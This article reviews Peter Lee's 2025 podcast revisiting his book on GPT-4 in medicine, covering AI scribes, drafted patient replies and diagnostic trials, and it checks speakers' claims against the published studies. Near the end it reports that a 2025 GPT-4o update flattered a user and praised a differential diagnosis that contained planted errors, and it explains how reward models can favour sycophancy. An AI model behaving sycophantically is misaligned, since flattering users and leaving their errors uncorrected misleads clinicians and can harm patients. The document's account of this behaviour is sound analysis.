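# Peter Lee's podcast series "The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited" (2025)

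## The 2023 book and the series that checked it

*The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* is a podcast series about generative AI in health care. Microsoft Research released an introduction and eleven episodes between March and August 2025. The host, computer scientist Peter Lee, had published *The AI Revolution in Medicine: GPT-4 and Beyond* with two coauthors in 2023. The book predicted how OpenAI's language model GPT-4 would affect medicine. Two years later, he asked clinicians, developers, patient advocates, ethicists and researchers which predictions had come true.

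Lee is a computer scientist, not a doctor. According to Microsoft Research's biography of him, he was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University from 1987 to 2010, headed its computer science department, and set up a new technology office at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Microsoft hired him to run its research laboratory in Redmond (Microsoft, 2010). He later became head of all of Microsoft Research and held that post while he made the series. Early in 2026 he became president of Microsoft Science. GeekWire reported that he described the move as a way to manage less and do more technical work. In October, Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, reported that Lee was leaving Microsoft after 16 years and planned to advise the Formula 1 team on AI.

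### How the book came about

OpenAI gave Lee access to GPT-4, then called Davinci 3, while the model was still secret. In the introduction to *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, Lee recalls that he did not believe Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI when they first presented it to him. He jokingly calls his change of mind the "nine stages of AI grief", of which he names seven. After scepticism, he felt annoyed, because his colleagues were impressed and he thought the technology was duping them. He then grew concerned as Microsoft prepared to bet heavily on something he did not believe in. He reached amazement only when he tried the model himself, and then entered a period he calls "intensity", when he lost sleep and ran as many experiments as he could. He felt chagrin when he found how hard the model was to put to use. The last stage is enlightenment, by which he means accepting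 that the world has changed and getting down to work, though he does not claim to have reached it.

Many of his experiments were medical, and he soon felt out of his depth. In the first of the series' two roundtables, which Microsoft Research released on 15 May 2025, he describes phoning Isaac "Zak" Kohane, a paediatric endocrinologist who chairs Harvard Medical School's department of biomedical informatics. Kohane was torn between his view of Lee as a sober man and Lee's claim that something Kohane had expected to be 30 years away had already arrived, and he decided he had to see it.

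An email turned the experiments into a book. Three or four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a colleague who ran a clinic wrote to Lee, delighted that the receptionist was already using it to write after-visit notes to patients. Lee and Kohane knew that the technology tended to make things up, and they thought somebody should explain what it could and could not do. Kohane suspected that two professors would write something nobody could read, so he called Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist he had known for some 25 years, who had just left her job as Boston bureau chief of Bloomberg News. Goldberg was used to Kohane talking her out of scientific hype, so when he called at seven in the morning, beside himself after trying the model, she took it seriously.

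The three of them wrote in secret about a product that almost no doctor, nurse or patient had used. They could report what GPT-4 did when they typed medical questions into it, but they had to guess how a hospital would use it or pay for it.

### How a language model writes, and why it can be wrong

The clinic's receptionist was relying on a language model, which produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model. During training, the model predicts each next token in enormous quantities of text, and a computer adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Further training, partly on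 people's ratings of the model's answers, turns the model into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

No step in that procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Thousands of pages give the same dose for a common drug, so the most likely continuation is usually correct. For a rare disease or an obscure journal article, the model may have very little to go on, but the same calculation still produces a fluent sentence with a plausible dose or citation. Training can make this worse, because scoring that gives credit for correct answers but none for "I don't know" rewards guessing. The false statements, called hallucinations, read just like the true ones.

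A model also has no information about a particular patient unless someone puts it into the prompt, the text that the model receives. One remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a separate program searches the patient's chart for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Lee admits that he did not know of the method when he wrote the book, and that when he first learned of it he thought it would end hallucinations, which proved harder than he expected. Seth Hain, who heads research and development at Epic, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, called the method "somewhat brittle". Kohane attributed the weakness to the search, which relies on rules of thumb and lacks the model's reasoning power. He wondered whether the method was a stopgap, since newer models could take in about a million tokens at once and might read the entire record.

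Goldberg wanted to know whether hallucination was getting better, because she had heard both that it was and that it wasn't. Lee said in May 2025 that rates had fallen dramatically in the basic models, but that the newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were for the moment hallucinating more than the simpler ones. He gave no figures. Kohane was less troubled because, he said, doctors mostly use a model to jog their memory and then judge the answer for themselves. That may well be true of doctors, but it offers no reassurance in the case that prompted the book, where a receptionist used the model and a patient read the answer.

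### What the authors predicted

The two roundtables and the passages that Lee reads aloud from the book give its main predictions:

- Software would relieve clinicians of much of their paperwork, including the writing of notes on consultations.
- A model would act as a second set of eyes and catch mistakes such as a wrong dose.
- Patients would use it to understand their own care and find their way through the health system.
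- People who have a mobile phone but no doctor, a large part of the half of humanity without decent care, would gain access to medical knowledge.
- Biomedical research would speed up, and data on whole populations would yield new findings about health.
- The public needed to start debating the rules straight away, although regulating too early might mean regulating the wrong thing.

Kohane's condition for all this was "trust but verify," with a human in the loop to review what the model produces before anyone uses it.

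The book opens and closes with invented scenes. In the first, which Goldberg wrote with Kohane's help, a resident in an emergency department consults a chatbot "off label", for a purpose nobody has approved. In the second, an AI aide helps a woman manage her life and coordinates the services she uses. Kohane brought up the second scene at the second roundtable, which Microsoft Research released on 21 August 2025, after Lee had been a little critical of their foresight.

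Chapter 1, "First Contact", opens with a real event. Kohane had written a magazine article about using machine learning to help care for his 90-year-old mother, and about the emotional weight of doing so. The article touched Lee, whose father was 89, ill, and living in Southern California while Lee was in the Pacific Northwest. Lee wondered whether an AI could pretend to be him, so that his father always had someone to talk to, and whether it could one day preserve something of his father. He gave GPT-4 the article and asked it to play Kohane while he played the mother. GPT-4 refused and reprimanded him: "I think that Zak and his mother deserve better than that."

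The exchange startled Lee, and he says it changed the book. He and his coauthors had been thinking about diagnosis, errors and clerical work, and they began to write as well about what it means for people to look after one another. By 2025 they were discussing the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with its user when it should not. Kohane recalled arguing fiercely with the early GPT-4 about biology, and said the arguments had made him trust it more.

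### The series

By 2025 the three authors were considering a second edition. Lee thought that would be too painful and proposed a podcast instead. The other two had the same objection to a podcast, but the three chose it over a new edition. Microsoft Research's page for *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* lists the episodes as follows.

| Date (2025) | Guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Christopher Longhurst (UC San Diego Health), Sara Murray (UC San Francisco Health) | AI in the clinic |
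| 3 April | Matthew Lungren (Microsoft), Seth Hain (Epic) | Building the products |
| 17 April | Dave deBronkart (patient advocate), Christina Farr (consultant and investor) | Patients and consumers |
| 1 May | Laura Adams (National Academy of Medicine), Vardit Ravitsky (Hastings Center for Bioethics), Roxana Daneshjou (Stanford) | Laws, norms and ethics |
| 15 May | Carey Goldberg, Zak Kohane | First roundtable |
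| 29 May | Ethan Mollick (Wharton School), Azeem Azhar (Exponential View) | Work and organisations |
| 12 June | Bill Gates (Gates Foundation), Sébastien Bubeck (OpenAI) | The technology's direction |
| 10 July | Daphne Koller (Insitro), Noubar Afeyan (Flagship Pioneering), Eric Topol (Scripps Research) | Biomedical research |
| 24 July | Morgan Cheatham (Boston Children's Hospital), Daniel Chen (Kaiser Permanente's medical school) | Medical education |
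| 7 August | Umair Shah (former Washington State health secretary), Gianrico Farrugia (Mayo Clinic) | Public health and hospital leadership |
| 21 August | Carey Goldberg, Zak Kohane | Second roundtable |

Lee asks many of his guests how they would explain their job to their mother and what contact they had with AI before and after ChatGPT. At the roundtables, he plays clips from the preceding episodes and asks his coauthors whether they had foreseen these developments in the book.

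### How much weight the testimony can bear

All of this is expert opinion, and Lee, who gathered it, had an interest in the conclusion. He was assessing his own book, with the help of his two co-authors, on a podcast that his employer, Microsoft, produced. Microsoft has its own AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It also turned the guests' "takeaways" into an article, starting with the claim that AI can strengthen the bond between doctors and patients.

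Several guests had ties to Lee or to Microsoft. Lungren is chief scientific officer of Microsoft's health business, Bubeck worked at Microsoft before he moved to OpenAI, and Gates co-founded the company. Shah told Lee that reading the book had helped make him a champion of the technology (Lee, Shah and Farrugia, *Reimagining healthcare delivery and public health with AI*). The dean of the medical school where Chen studies picked him for the interview. Lee has sat on the school's board since 2016, according to his Microsoft Research profile page, *Peter Lee*. Farrugia is chief executive of Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, which elected Lee to its board of trustees on 9 May 2025, three months before Farrugia's episode came out. Mayo also began a project with Microsoft Research in 2025 to develop AI models for diagnosis and personalised care, according to HLTH (2026).

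Praise for AI from people in these positions should count for less than their complaints, and they do have some. Longhurst's own study of AI-drafted replies to patients found no clear time savings. Gates was surprised by how little AI had reached poor countries.

The choice of guests also biases the picture. Longhurst and Murray lead the adoption of AI at their hospitals, and Cheatham is a partner in an investment firm as well as a resident. Goldberg admired deBronkart, who had researched his own kidney cancer, but pointed out that he is nothing like a typical patient. In the final episode, Lee wondered whether two such impressive trainees had given him a skewed view. Microsoft Research introduces none of the twenty outside guests as a nurse or a family doctor, although the authors had set out to say what AI would mean for nurses too.

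In the introduction, Lee asks what he and his coauthors got wrong, what they missed and what turned out harder than they had imagined. By the end of the first roundtable he was conceding "a lot of misses", and in the last episode he added that the book had focused on the individual doctor, nurse or patient and neglected the care team and the health system as a whole. His stated purpose for the series, to bring listeners to the stage of "enlightenment", is less helpful. That framing makes scepticism a phase that people grow out of, which leaves little room for someone who has looked at the evidence and remains a sceptic.

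Farrugia told Lee that generative AI had been useful at Mayo Clinic from the start and had never been disruptive. Lee tried "pretty hard", by his own account, to get him to admit to some period of headache, but failed and took him at his word. Kohane accepted that there had been no disruption but concluded that Mayo had absorbed the technology without using it fully. He said he had yet to see evidence of a leap in quality there, and that fewer readmissions, complications and errors over the past year would prove him wrong.

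## Clinical notes, patient messages and the time they were meant to save

Hospitals first tried generative AI for answering patients' messages and writing up consultations. Patients send the messages through an online portal, and doctors often reply late in the evening, in what they call "pajama time", usually without being paid for it. In Microsoft Research's *The reality of generative AI in the clinic*, Christopher Longhurst said that UC San Diego Health was one of the first two US health systems to put GPT inside its electronic health record.

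Longhurst had been a reviewer for a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on the forum Reddit with answers from doctors. News outlets ran headlines saying the chatbot was better and more empathetic. Longhurst thought it mainly had more time. Its answers were three or four paragraphs long and the doctors' were three or four sentences, so the supposedly blinded reviewers could easily tell them apart. He concluded that a model could save doctors time, and called Epic, which was already working with Microsoft to build GPT into its software.

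### How the message tool works

When a patient's message arrives, Epic's software sends it to GPT with parts of the chart, such as the patient's medical problems, medicines and past operations. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the version at Stanford, which helped design the tool. There, a cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first sorts the message into one of four types: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. Each type has its own prompt, and the software adds details such as the patient's age, allergies and the note from the last visit. GPT-4 then writes a draft reply.

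The clinician sees the draft beside the message, with one button to edit it and another to start a blank reply. San Diego deliberately left out a "send now" button to add an extra step, but a hurried doctor could presumably still open the draft and send it unchanged. If the doctor starts from the draft, the software adds a line telling the patient that part of the message was generated automatically and that the doctor reviewed and edited it.

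Longhurst said that a Californian legislator heard about this line and proposed a law that now requires providers to disclose any communication with patients that uses AI. According to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*, the law took effect on 1 January 2025 and requires a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. But the California Legislature's *California AB 3030 Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024) is narrower than Longhurst's description. It applies only to messages about a patient's clinical information, and exempts any that a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed. In August 2024, the Medical Board of California (2024) listed that exemption among recent amendments to the bill.

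The law inspired by San Diego's disclosure does not require San Diego to disclose, because its clinicians review every draft. Longhurst doubted that hospitals could disclose every use of AI, and gave scheduling and billing as examples. The law does not cover messages about either subject, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

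### What the San Diego and Stanford studies measured

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the tool in the summer of 2023 with 52 volunteer primary care doctors at San Diego. The researchers chose 25 at random to get it immediately. The other 27 got it three weeks later and served as a comparison until then. Another 70 doctors in the same departments, who had not volunteered, worked without it. The researchers used the record system's logs to time 10,679 replies.

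The study was designed to detect a 20% cut in the time doctors spent on messages. Doctors with the tool took 21.8% longer to read a message, perhaps because they had to read the draft as well. They spent an estimated 5.9% less time replying, which could easily be chance, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Longhurst, the study's senior author, told Lee that he had expected the tool to save time and had been wrong.

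He gave Lee other details from memory, and several differ from the paper:

| | Longhurst on the podcast | Tai-Seale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time per message | About 30 seconds | Median of 56 to 71 seconds to reply, after 21 to 32 seconds to read |
| Length of replies | Two to three times longer | 17.9% longer |
| Study design | Doctors gave the tool up for a month | Late adopters waited three weeks; no withdrawal period |

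The two figures for length may differ only because they measure different things. At one point Longhurst compared replies that doctors had based on a draft with replies they had written without one. The paper's 17.9% is an average over all replies by doctors who had the tool, including those for which they ignored the draft. If they used about one draft in five, as clinicians did at Stanford, the replies based on drafts would have to be roughly twice as long as the others to produce that average. The paper does not report a separate figure for replies based on drafts.

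Longhurst uses the time per message to explain why the tool could never have saved much. He said a busy primary care doctor gets about 30 messages a day, which take 15 minutes at 30 seconds each. He also said the doctor works one to two hours after clinic, with messages taking about 15 minutes and notes taking most of the rest. On those figures, a tool that halved the time spent on messages would save seven or eight minutes.

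The logs suggest that messages are a bigger burden. Before they had the tool, the San Diego volunteers typically spent about 25 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds replying, or almost 50 minutes for 30 messages. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (2024) puts the time for each extra message at more than two minutes, including looking things up and placing orders. Longhurst may still be right about the evenings, if doctors answer most messages during the day. But halving the 50 minutes would have been well worthwhile, and the drafts did not come close to doing that.

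Two examples in the San Diego paper help to explain why. In both, the doctor kept the draft's pleasantries but still had to work out the medical advice. One patient had written about a painful elbow, and the draft suggested a possible X-ray or physical therapy, though the tool was not supposed to give clinical advice. The doctor kept only the first sentence, about the patient's knee feeling better, and wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first. Another doctor kept the draft's good wishes for a trip to Thailand but questioned the dose of a drug that the draft had offered to prescribe.

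Longhurst reported very few hallucinations. He told Lee about a draft that referred a patient to a Californian helpline for quitting marijuana. The doctor had never heard of the helpline and had to look it up, but it was real. One doctor in the study, however, worried about missing inaccuracies when busy. Longhurst was also certain that patients benefited from the friendlier tone, but his evidence was that the replies were longer. The study surveyed doctors, not patients, and some of the doctors found the drafts too nice and too wordy.

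The Stanford study ran that same summer with 162 clinicians, including nurses and pharmacists. Garcia and colleagues compared five weeks with the tool to five weeks before it, without a control group. Clinicians used 20% of the drafts available to them, and the time they spent did not change significantly. But in surveys, their average mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4.

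Longhurst cites this as a reduction in burnout, and editing a draft is plausibly less tiring than writing from scratch, even if it takes just as long. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. The average clinician used fewer than nine drafts in the five weeks, which seems too few to make a whole job feel so much easier. Only 73 people answered both surveys, and the researchers warn that novelty and the knowledge of being studied may have improved the scores.

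Longhurst believes nurses might gain more than doctors from AI-drafted replies, since they answer more routine questions. He pointed to work at the University of Colorado by English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*. Stanford's results partly support him. Gastroenterology nurses would recommend the tool to colleagues, but most of the only five primary care nurses who answered would not. Primary care pharmacists were the heaviest users, taking up 44% of their drafts.

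Later research has found much the same. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the trials in working clinics, staff used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt less burdened, but the time savings were inconsistent.

### AI scribes

If notes take up most of a doctor's evening, an AI scribe could save more time than a message tool. The scribe records the consultation, with the patient's consent, and speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. Deciding what belongs in the note is harder, because a patient with a sore knee may also talk about a cousin's wedding. In Microsoft Research's *Real-world healthcare AI development and deployment*, Matthew Lungren said that Nuance, the medical dictation company that Microsoft acquired, had been working on this problem since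 about 2013. For years Nuance needed people to make the selection, which was too laborious to offer widely. GPT-4 could select the relevant details and draft the note, leaving the clinician to check and correct it. By early 2025, according to Lungren, 500 institutions were using Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot.

Sara Murray, chief health AI officer at UC San Francisco Health (UCSF), has offered scribes to all doctors in its outpatient clinics. She told Lee that about half of them had signed up and "about a third of them" were using the tool, though it is unclear whether she meant a third of all the doctors or of those who had signed up. She does not use one because she works on the wards. A ward doctor mostly updates yesterday's note, which the scribes did not yet take into account, and often makes decisions hours after talking to the patient, when the test results come in. Nurses enter numbers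 in columns, so they would have to start reading blood pressures and pain scores aloud for the software to pick them up.

UCSF surveyed clinicians before and after they began using a scribe and checked their answers against data from the electronic record. The clinicians reported that their work was more manageable and that they finished their notes sooner, which largely matched the data. They did not save enough time to see more patients, and UCSF has told them it does not expect them to. They most valued relief from the mental effort of typing and listening at once. Before they had the scribe, even the fast typists could not look their patients in the eye. Murray gave no figures and mentioned no comparison group, so this is weaker evidence than the San Diego study.

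At the first roundtable from Microsoft Research, Kohane said he doubted that any technology had ever spread faster than AI scribes. He found this bizarre because hospitals normally adopt only what brings in money, and insurers pay them nothing extra for using a scribe. He thought doctors liked scribes too much to give them up. Murray added that many companies compete to sell scribes, which has made them better and cheaper. A hospital may also recover the cost indirectly if scribes reduce burnout, since burnt-out doctors tend to leave or cut their hours.

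Lee thought it was easy to predict that AI would write clinical notes, because clinics were already paying for human scribes, some of whom listened in by phone from India. But he disagreed with colleagues about whether Microsoft should make an AI scribe. He would have preferred 50 other companies to build them on Microsoft's cloud, partly because he did not expect health systems to pay for something that brought in no revenue. Two years later, he said, "I've been proven wrong."

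Neither of Lee's coauthors was ready to accept that AI saves no time. Goldberg had heard from doctors who no longer took work home. She had also watched a primary care doctor test two AI scribes on a patient who talked for half an hour about vacations and many other things, and both scribes picked out what was medically relevant.

She may be right about notes, where there is more time to save, but doctors' impressions of time saved are unreliable. At Stanford, 12 of the 13 survey comments about time were favourable, but the logs showed no saving.

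Kohane suspected that doctors in the trials were being "incredibly meticulous" because they knew that someone was watching. Once the attention moved elsewhere, he said, they would check less, "for the better and for the worse". He could well be right, but this is an uncomfortable defence of the technology. Doctors would be saving time by reviewing less, and he and his coauthors had relied on that review as the safeguard that justified using AI at all.

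There is also a case for doctors writing their own notes. Lee recalled Seth Hain of Epic telling him that doctors do much of their thinking while they write and review them. Kohane agreed. He said that when he was a trainee, doctors met after each clinic to criticize one another's cases, but that these conferences had mostly disappeared. He wanted the scribe to take over that role and ask the doctor, "did you think about that?"

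### Why hospitals gain less than their doctors

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, told Lee that the same thing happens well outside medicine. In Microsoft Research's *What AI’s impact on individuals means for the health workforce and industry*, he said that studies often find people working 20 to 40% better with AI, while their organisations see little of the gain. He said the only response managers know to a doctor who suddenly gets 60% more done is to fire 40% of the others, which is not a good one, so people keep quiet about what AI does for them. Fear of regulators also discourages hospitals from changing anything, and many organisations have long relied on consultants and software suppliers to tell them how to work.

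Mollick's remedy is "the crowd and the lab". The crowd is the staff, who experiment within legal and ethical limits and share what they learn. The lab is an internal group that does its own research, for instance on which paperwork the organisation could abolish. He thinks hospitals should not wait for Microsoft to do this for them.

Lee recognised the problem. In the final roundtable from Microsoft Research, he said that individual programmers at Microsoft were 20 to 30% more productive with AI but that a team of 25 was not. The gains began to show only when the company tried smaller teams whose members could each work on every part of a program. Kohane compared this with Fred Brooks's "mythical man-month", the observation that adding people to a software project adds coordination work. A better note from the surgeon would not prevent the kind of failure he described in medicine, where a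 patient has an expensive heart transplant, goes home without blood thinners and has a stroke.

Lee wondered whether doctors should see fewer patients. If they saw 20% fewer each day and used the time, along with AI, to coordinate care so well that each patient's treatment took half as long, he thought a health system might treat twice as many people in a year. His figures give 1.6 times as many, assuming that halving treatment time also halves each patient's visits. That would still be a large gain, but he offered no evidence that better coordination can halve treatment time, and Goldberg replied that she knew of no sign yet that AI was shortening treatment or making doctors more efficient.

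Much of the AI use that does help doctors is unofficial. Murray describes complex cases to ChatGPT on her ward rounds, explains her thinking and asks what else she should consider. She says the suggestions are often useful and encourages residents (doctors in training) to do the same. Lee asked whether he should be impressed or concerned that Murray, UCSF's head of AI, was using ChatGPT "off label", and she said she was not ashamed of it. Kohane saw a disconnect between a hospital that must examine every tool before adopting it and doctors who use AI on their own phones. Goldberg was frustrated that hospitals did not make a practice that helps patients the norm.

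UCSF is cautious because of its experience with prediction programs. Before generative AI, its medical records supplier offered one that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that clinics could double-book the slots. Murray saw that it was likely to pick out patients by race and body weight, and that some of them would be the people she most needed to see. Her team also found that rolling a pair of dice predicted the length of hospital stays better than another program did. UCSF now expects anyone who proposes a tool to say who will use it and how, and many proposals fail at that point.

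Some hospitals have compromised by giving staff a chatbot on a system that complies with US health privacy law. New York University was among the first, Lungren said, and at least 30 institutions have done the same. This keeps patients' details off public websites and lets the hospital see what staff use AI for, and so which uses deserve a dedicated product. Mollick recommends a similar approach.

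The same gap exists in medical schools, where students are often ahead of their teachers. Kohane said that a first-year student who knows the tools can learn better and faster than classmates who rely on the curriculum, and that the faculty do not know how to teach them. The only advice that has lasted is to use the tools often. Murray said that teachers have to use them first.

Her own example shows why students still need teachers. A resident asked ChatGPT what could explain a patient's abnormal liver tests but left out a slightly raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, without realising that it mattered. ChatGPT's list of possible causes was wrong. Goldberg asked whether students should first learn to reason and write notes without AI, and guessed that they could start using it fairly early. The resident's mistake is a reason to wait longer, since a student has to know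 which findings matter before a model can help with them. AI could also help to teach this. The book had suggested that GPT-4 play a patient and then grade the student, but Lungren and Lee agreed that this had hardly happened.

### Specialties and care teams

Lee conceded that the book had focused on individuals and overlooked the care team. Kohane replied that medical schools make the same mistake, because they do not teach doctors to communicate as a team. Morgan Cheatham, the resident and investor whom Lee interviewed, argued that AI "collapses medical specialties onto themselves". A cardiologist may want to drain fluid from a patient with a failing heart, while a nephrologist wants to protect the kidneys. Cheatham asked how they can disagree when, in theory, there is one best answer for that patient. Goldberg took from him the idea that specialties exist only because no doctor can know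 everything, and that AI does not share this limit.

Kohane, an endocrinologist, has had such arguments over children in intensive care, and he agreed that specialists miss what lies outside their field. *NEJM AI*, the journal he edits, had just published a study in which AI found treatable liver disease in ultrasound scans of the heart. But Cheatham's example is weak, because the two specialists may know the same facts and still disagree about how much risk to the kidneys is worth taking for the heart. More knowledge does not settle that disagreement. Lee said similarly, later in the conversation, that even a superintelligent system would face medical cases that depend on value judgements.

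Someone still has to make the decision, and Kohane wants AI to do it. He calls this role the "quarterback", after the player who directs the attack in American football, and traces the idea to Guardian Angel, a project from 1994. The system would follow one patient all the time and make decisions using the specialists' advice. It would be most useful after the patient goes home, when three doctors may give instructions that are harmful in combination and only an alert nurse or family doctor notices. Because there are too few doctors, he expects that only a lucky few would have a human quarterback helped by AI, while everyone else would have the AI alone. It would have to be shown to work under supervision in clinics, as residents are. Lee described a system in a recent paper on diagnosis from Microsoft's AI team as "basically an AI quarterback", meant to consult other, specialised AIs, though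 diagnosis is only part of the job Kohane has in mind. Lee had also mentioned an experiment with Stanford on an AI agent that helps run tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists discuss a cancer patient, but he did not yet know whether it saved any time.

Kohane thinks Mayo Clinic already comes closest to this kind of teamwork, so if AI can improve a whole hospital, it should do so there early. His test for Mayo is whether it has fewer readmissions, complications and errors. This is better than counting notes or messages because it measures what happens to patients. But a well-run hospital might improve on all three without AI. To show that AI was the cause, Mayo would need to compare teams that have it with similar teams still waiting for it, as San Diego did with its doctors.

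## Diagnosis and research: AI as a second opinion and where it errs

The book's "second set of eyes" was meant to catch mistakes such as a wrong dose. In Microsoft's *Laws, norms, and ethics for AI in health*, Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and AI researcher at Stanford, told Lee that after her six-year-old daughter broke an arm, the hospital's after-visit summary gave the wrong dose of Tylenol (paracetamol). Daneshjou noticed the mistake herself, then gave ChatGPT the whole summary and asked whether it contained any mistakes. ChatGPT identified the wrong dose.

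At the final roundtable, Kohane told the story of his former student Atul Butte, a UCSF professor who had a rare tumour. Butte's wife sent Kohane the diagnosis and the tumour's mutations, and Kohane asked GPT-4, which was still secret, for the best treatment. Its answer cast doubt on the diagnosis because the mutations were not typical of that tumour. The diagnosis was wrong, and Butte's doctors changed both it and his treatment.

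Both stories are persuasive, but people remember the times a second opinion was right. The stories do not show how often a model flags a correct dose as an error or casts doubt on a correct diagnosis.

Hospitals had done little with the idea by 2025. Longhurst said that almost all of the book's guesses about clinical work were already happening at San Diego, but that his hospital was still exploring the use of AI to double-check medications and had not launched it. Lee said at the first roundtable that he had expected to see much more of this. Kohane thought hospitals would eventually buy software that reviews every order as a doctor makes it, provided it did not raise so many false alarms that doctors stopped reading them.

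In 2026 Lee told Signal Magazine, which Microsoft publishes, that the company's Dragon Copilot would be able to warn a doctor during a consultation that a new drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes. It would not suggest an alternative, because that would need regulatory approval. Lee thinks even the warning will be "pretty transformational". That seems optimistic, since prescribing software has issued interaction warnings for decades and doctors dismiss most of them.

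A study in Kenya comes closer to what the book described. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that ran in the background of the patient record at 15 clinics in Nairobi and interrupted clinicians only when it detected a likely serious error. The study covered 39,849 visits. In a sample reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers did not find a significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study.

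### Doctors with and without ChatGPT

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Microsoft Research about a trial in which doctors alone scored around 75%, ChatGPT alone 90%, and doctors with ChatGPT only 80%. Lee replayed the clip in the finale and said he found it profound but could not decide why. Goldberg wanted to know more about how the researchers had run the trial.

The figures match those in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. The trial gave 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine an hour each to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders, who did not know which doctors had access to GPT-4, awarded points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next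 steps. The percentages are therefore scores for reasoning, and a doctor who scored 75% did not necessarily get three in four diagnoses right.

| | Bubeck on the podcast | Goh and colleagues (median score) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | About 75% | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 90% | 92% |

After adjustment, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher (p = 0.60). The trial found no clear benefit for the doctors, whereas Bubeck described a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (p = 0.03), though with only six cases the interval ran from 2 to 30.

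Kohane blamed missing context. He said that telling a model everything relevant takes a lot of mental effort, and that stopping to do so breaks a doctor's concentration, like a novice cyclist who suddenly notices the balancing and falls off. When GPT-4 worked alone in the trial, the researchers wrote the prompt and gave it each complete case. Kolata (2024) reported in *A.I. Chatbots Defeated Doctors at Diagnosing Illness* that most of the doctors used it like a search engine, asking narrow questions, and that only a fraction realised they could paste in the whole case. The doctors also tended to stick to their own diagnosis when GPT-4 disagreed.

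Bubeck attributed this to the interface. He wants software that listens all the time, so that doctors don't have to type prompts, and that sends notifications rarely enough that doctors still read them. The Nairobi tool worked much like this, and the clinicians using it did improve. But neither a better interface nor fuller context will help a doctor who reads the right answer and rejects it. That may be the hardest of the three problems, because doctors are supposed to reject a model's answer when it is wrong.

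### Diagnosis one question at a time

The cases in the trial came with their findings already written out, whereas real doctors have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test of these decisions from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and requests more information from a separate model, which has the full case but reveals only what is requested. Each medical test has a price. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps the list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and the others argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for mistakes.

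In 2025 the system got 80% of the cases right. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without search engines or reference books, which probably widened the gap. Lee called the results impressive, at least on very hard, rare cases.

These simulations can show that a system asks sensible questions and does not order every test available, but they are less informative about how it would perform in a clinic. Simulated patients do not forget symptoms or play them down. When someone in the 2025 study requested a test that the real patient never had, the model holding the case made up a plausible result. The journal publishes cases because they are unusual, so the set excludes patients with little or nothing wrong and cannot show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. A contest between doctors and an AI also does not show how well they would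 work together, which was the problem in the earlier trial.

### Telling the doctor he is wrong

Lee gives every new model the same kind of test. He invents a patient, supplies physical exam findings and perhaps some lab results, and proposes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain them. He puts one textbook error in the list and leaves out something that belongs there. For a patient with sudden chest pain, for example, he might write that a heart attack lowers levels of the protein troponin, when it actually raises them, and omit a torn aorta.

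He then checks whether the model understands the case, whether it can spot the errors, and whether it will tell him he made them. By 2025 all the good models understood the case, but he said that telling him about his errors still seemed really hard for AI. One version of GPT-4o even praised him for the creativity of his differential diagnosis.

That version was an update that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days. Bubeck's explanation starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a higher score. In the standard method, it maximises

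reward − β × drift,

where drift measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and β sets the penalty for moving. The reward model only approximates what people want. If raters like praise a little too much, it gives praise extra points, and the harder the training pushes for points, the more praise the language model produces. Bubeck added that the reward model is itself a language model, so nobody knows exactly why it prefers one answer to another.

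OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model anyway, and none of its release checks tested for sycophancy.

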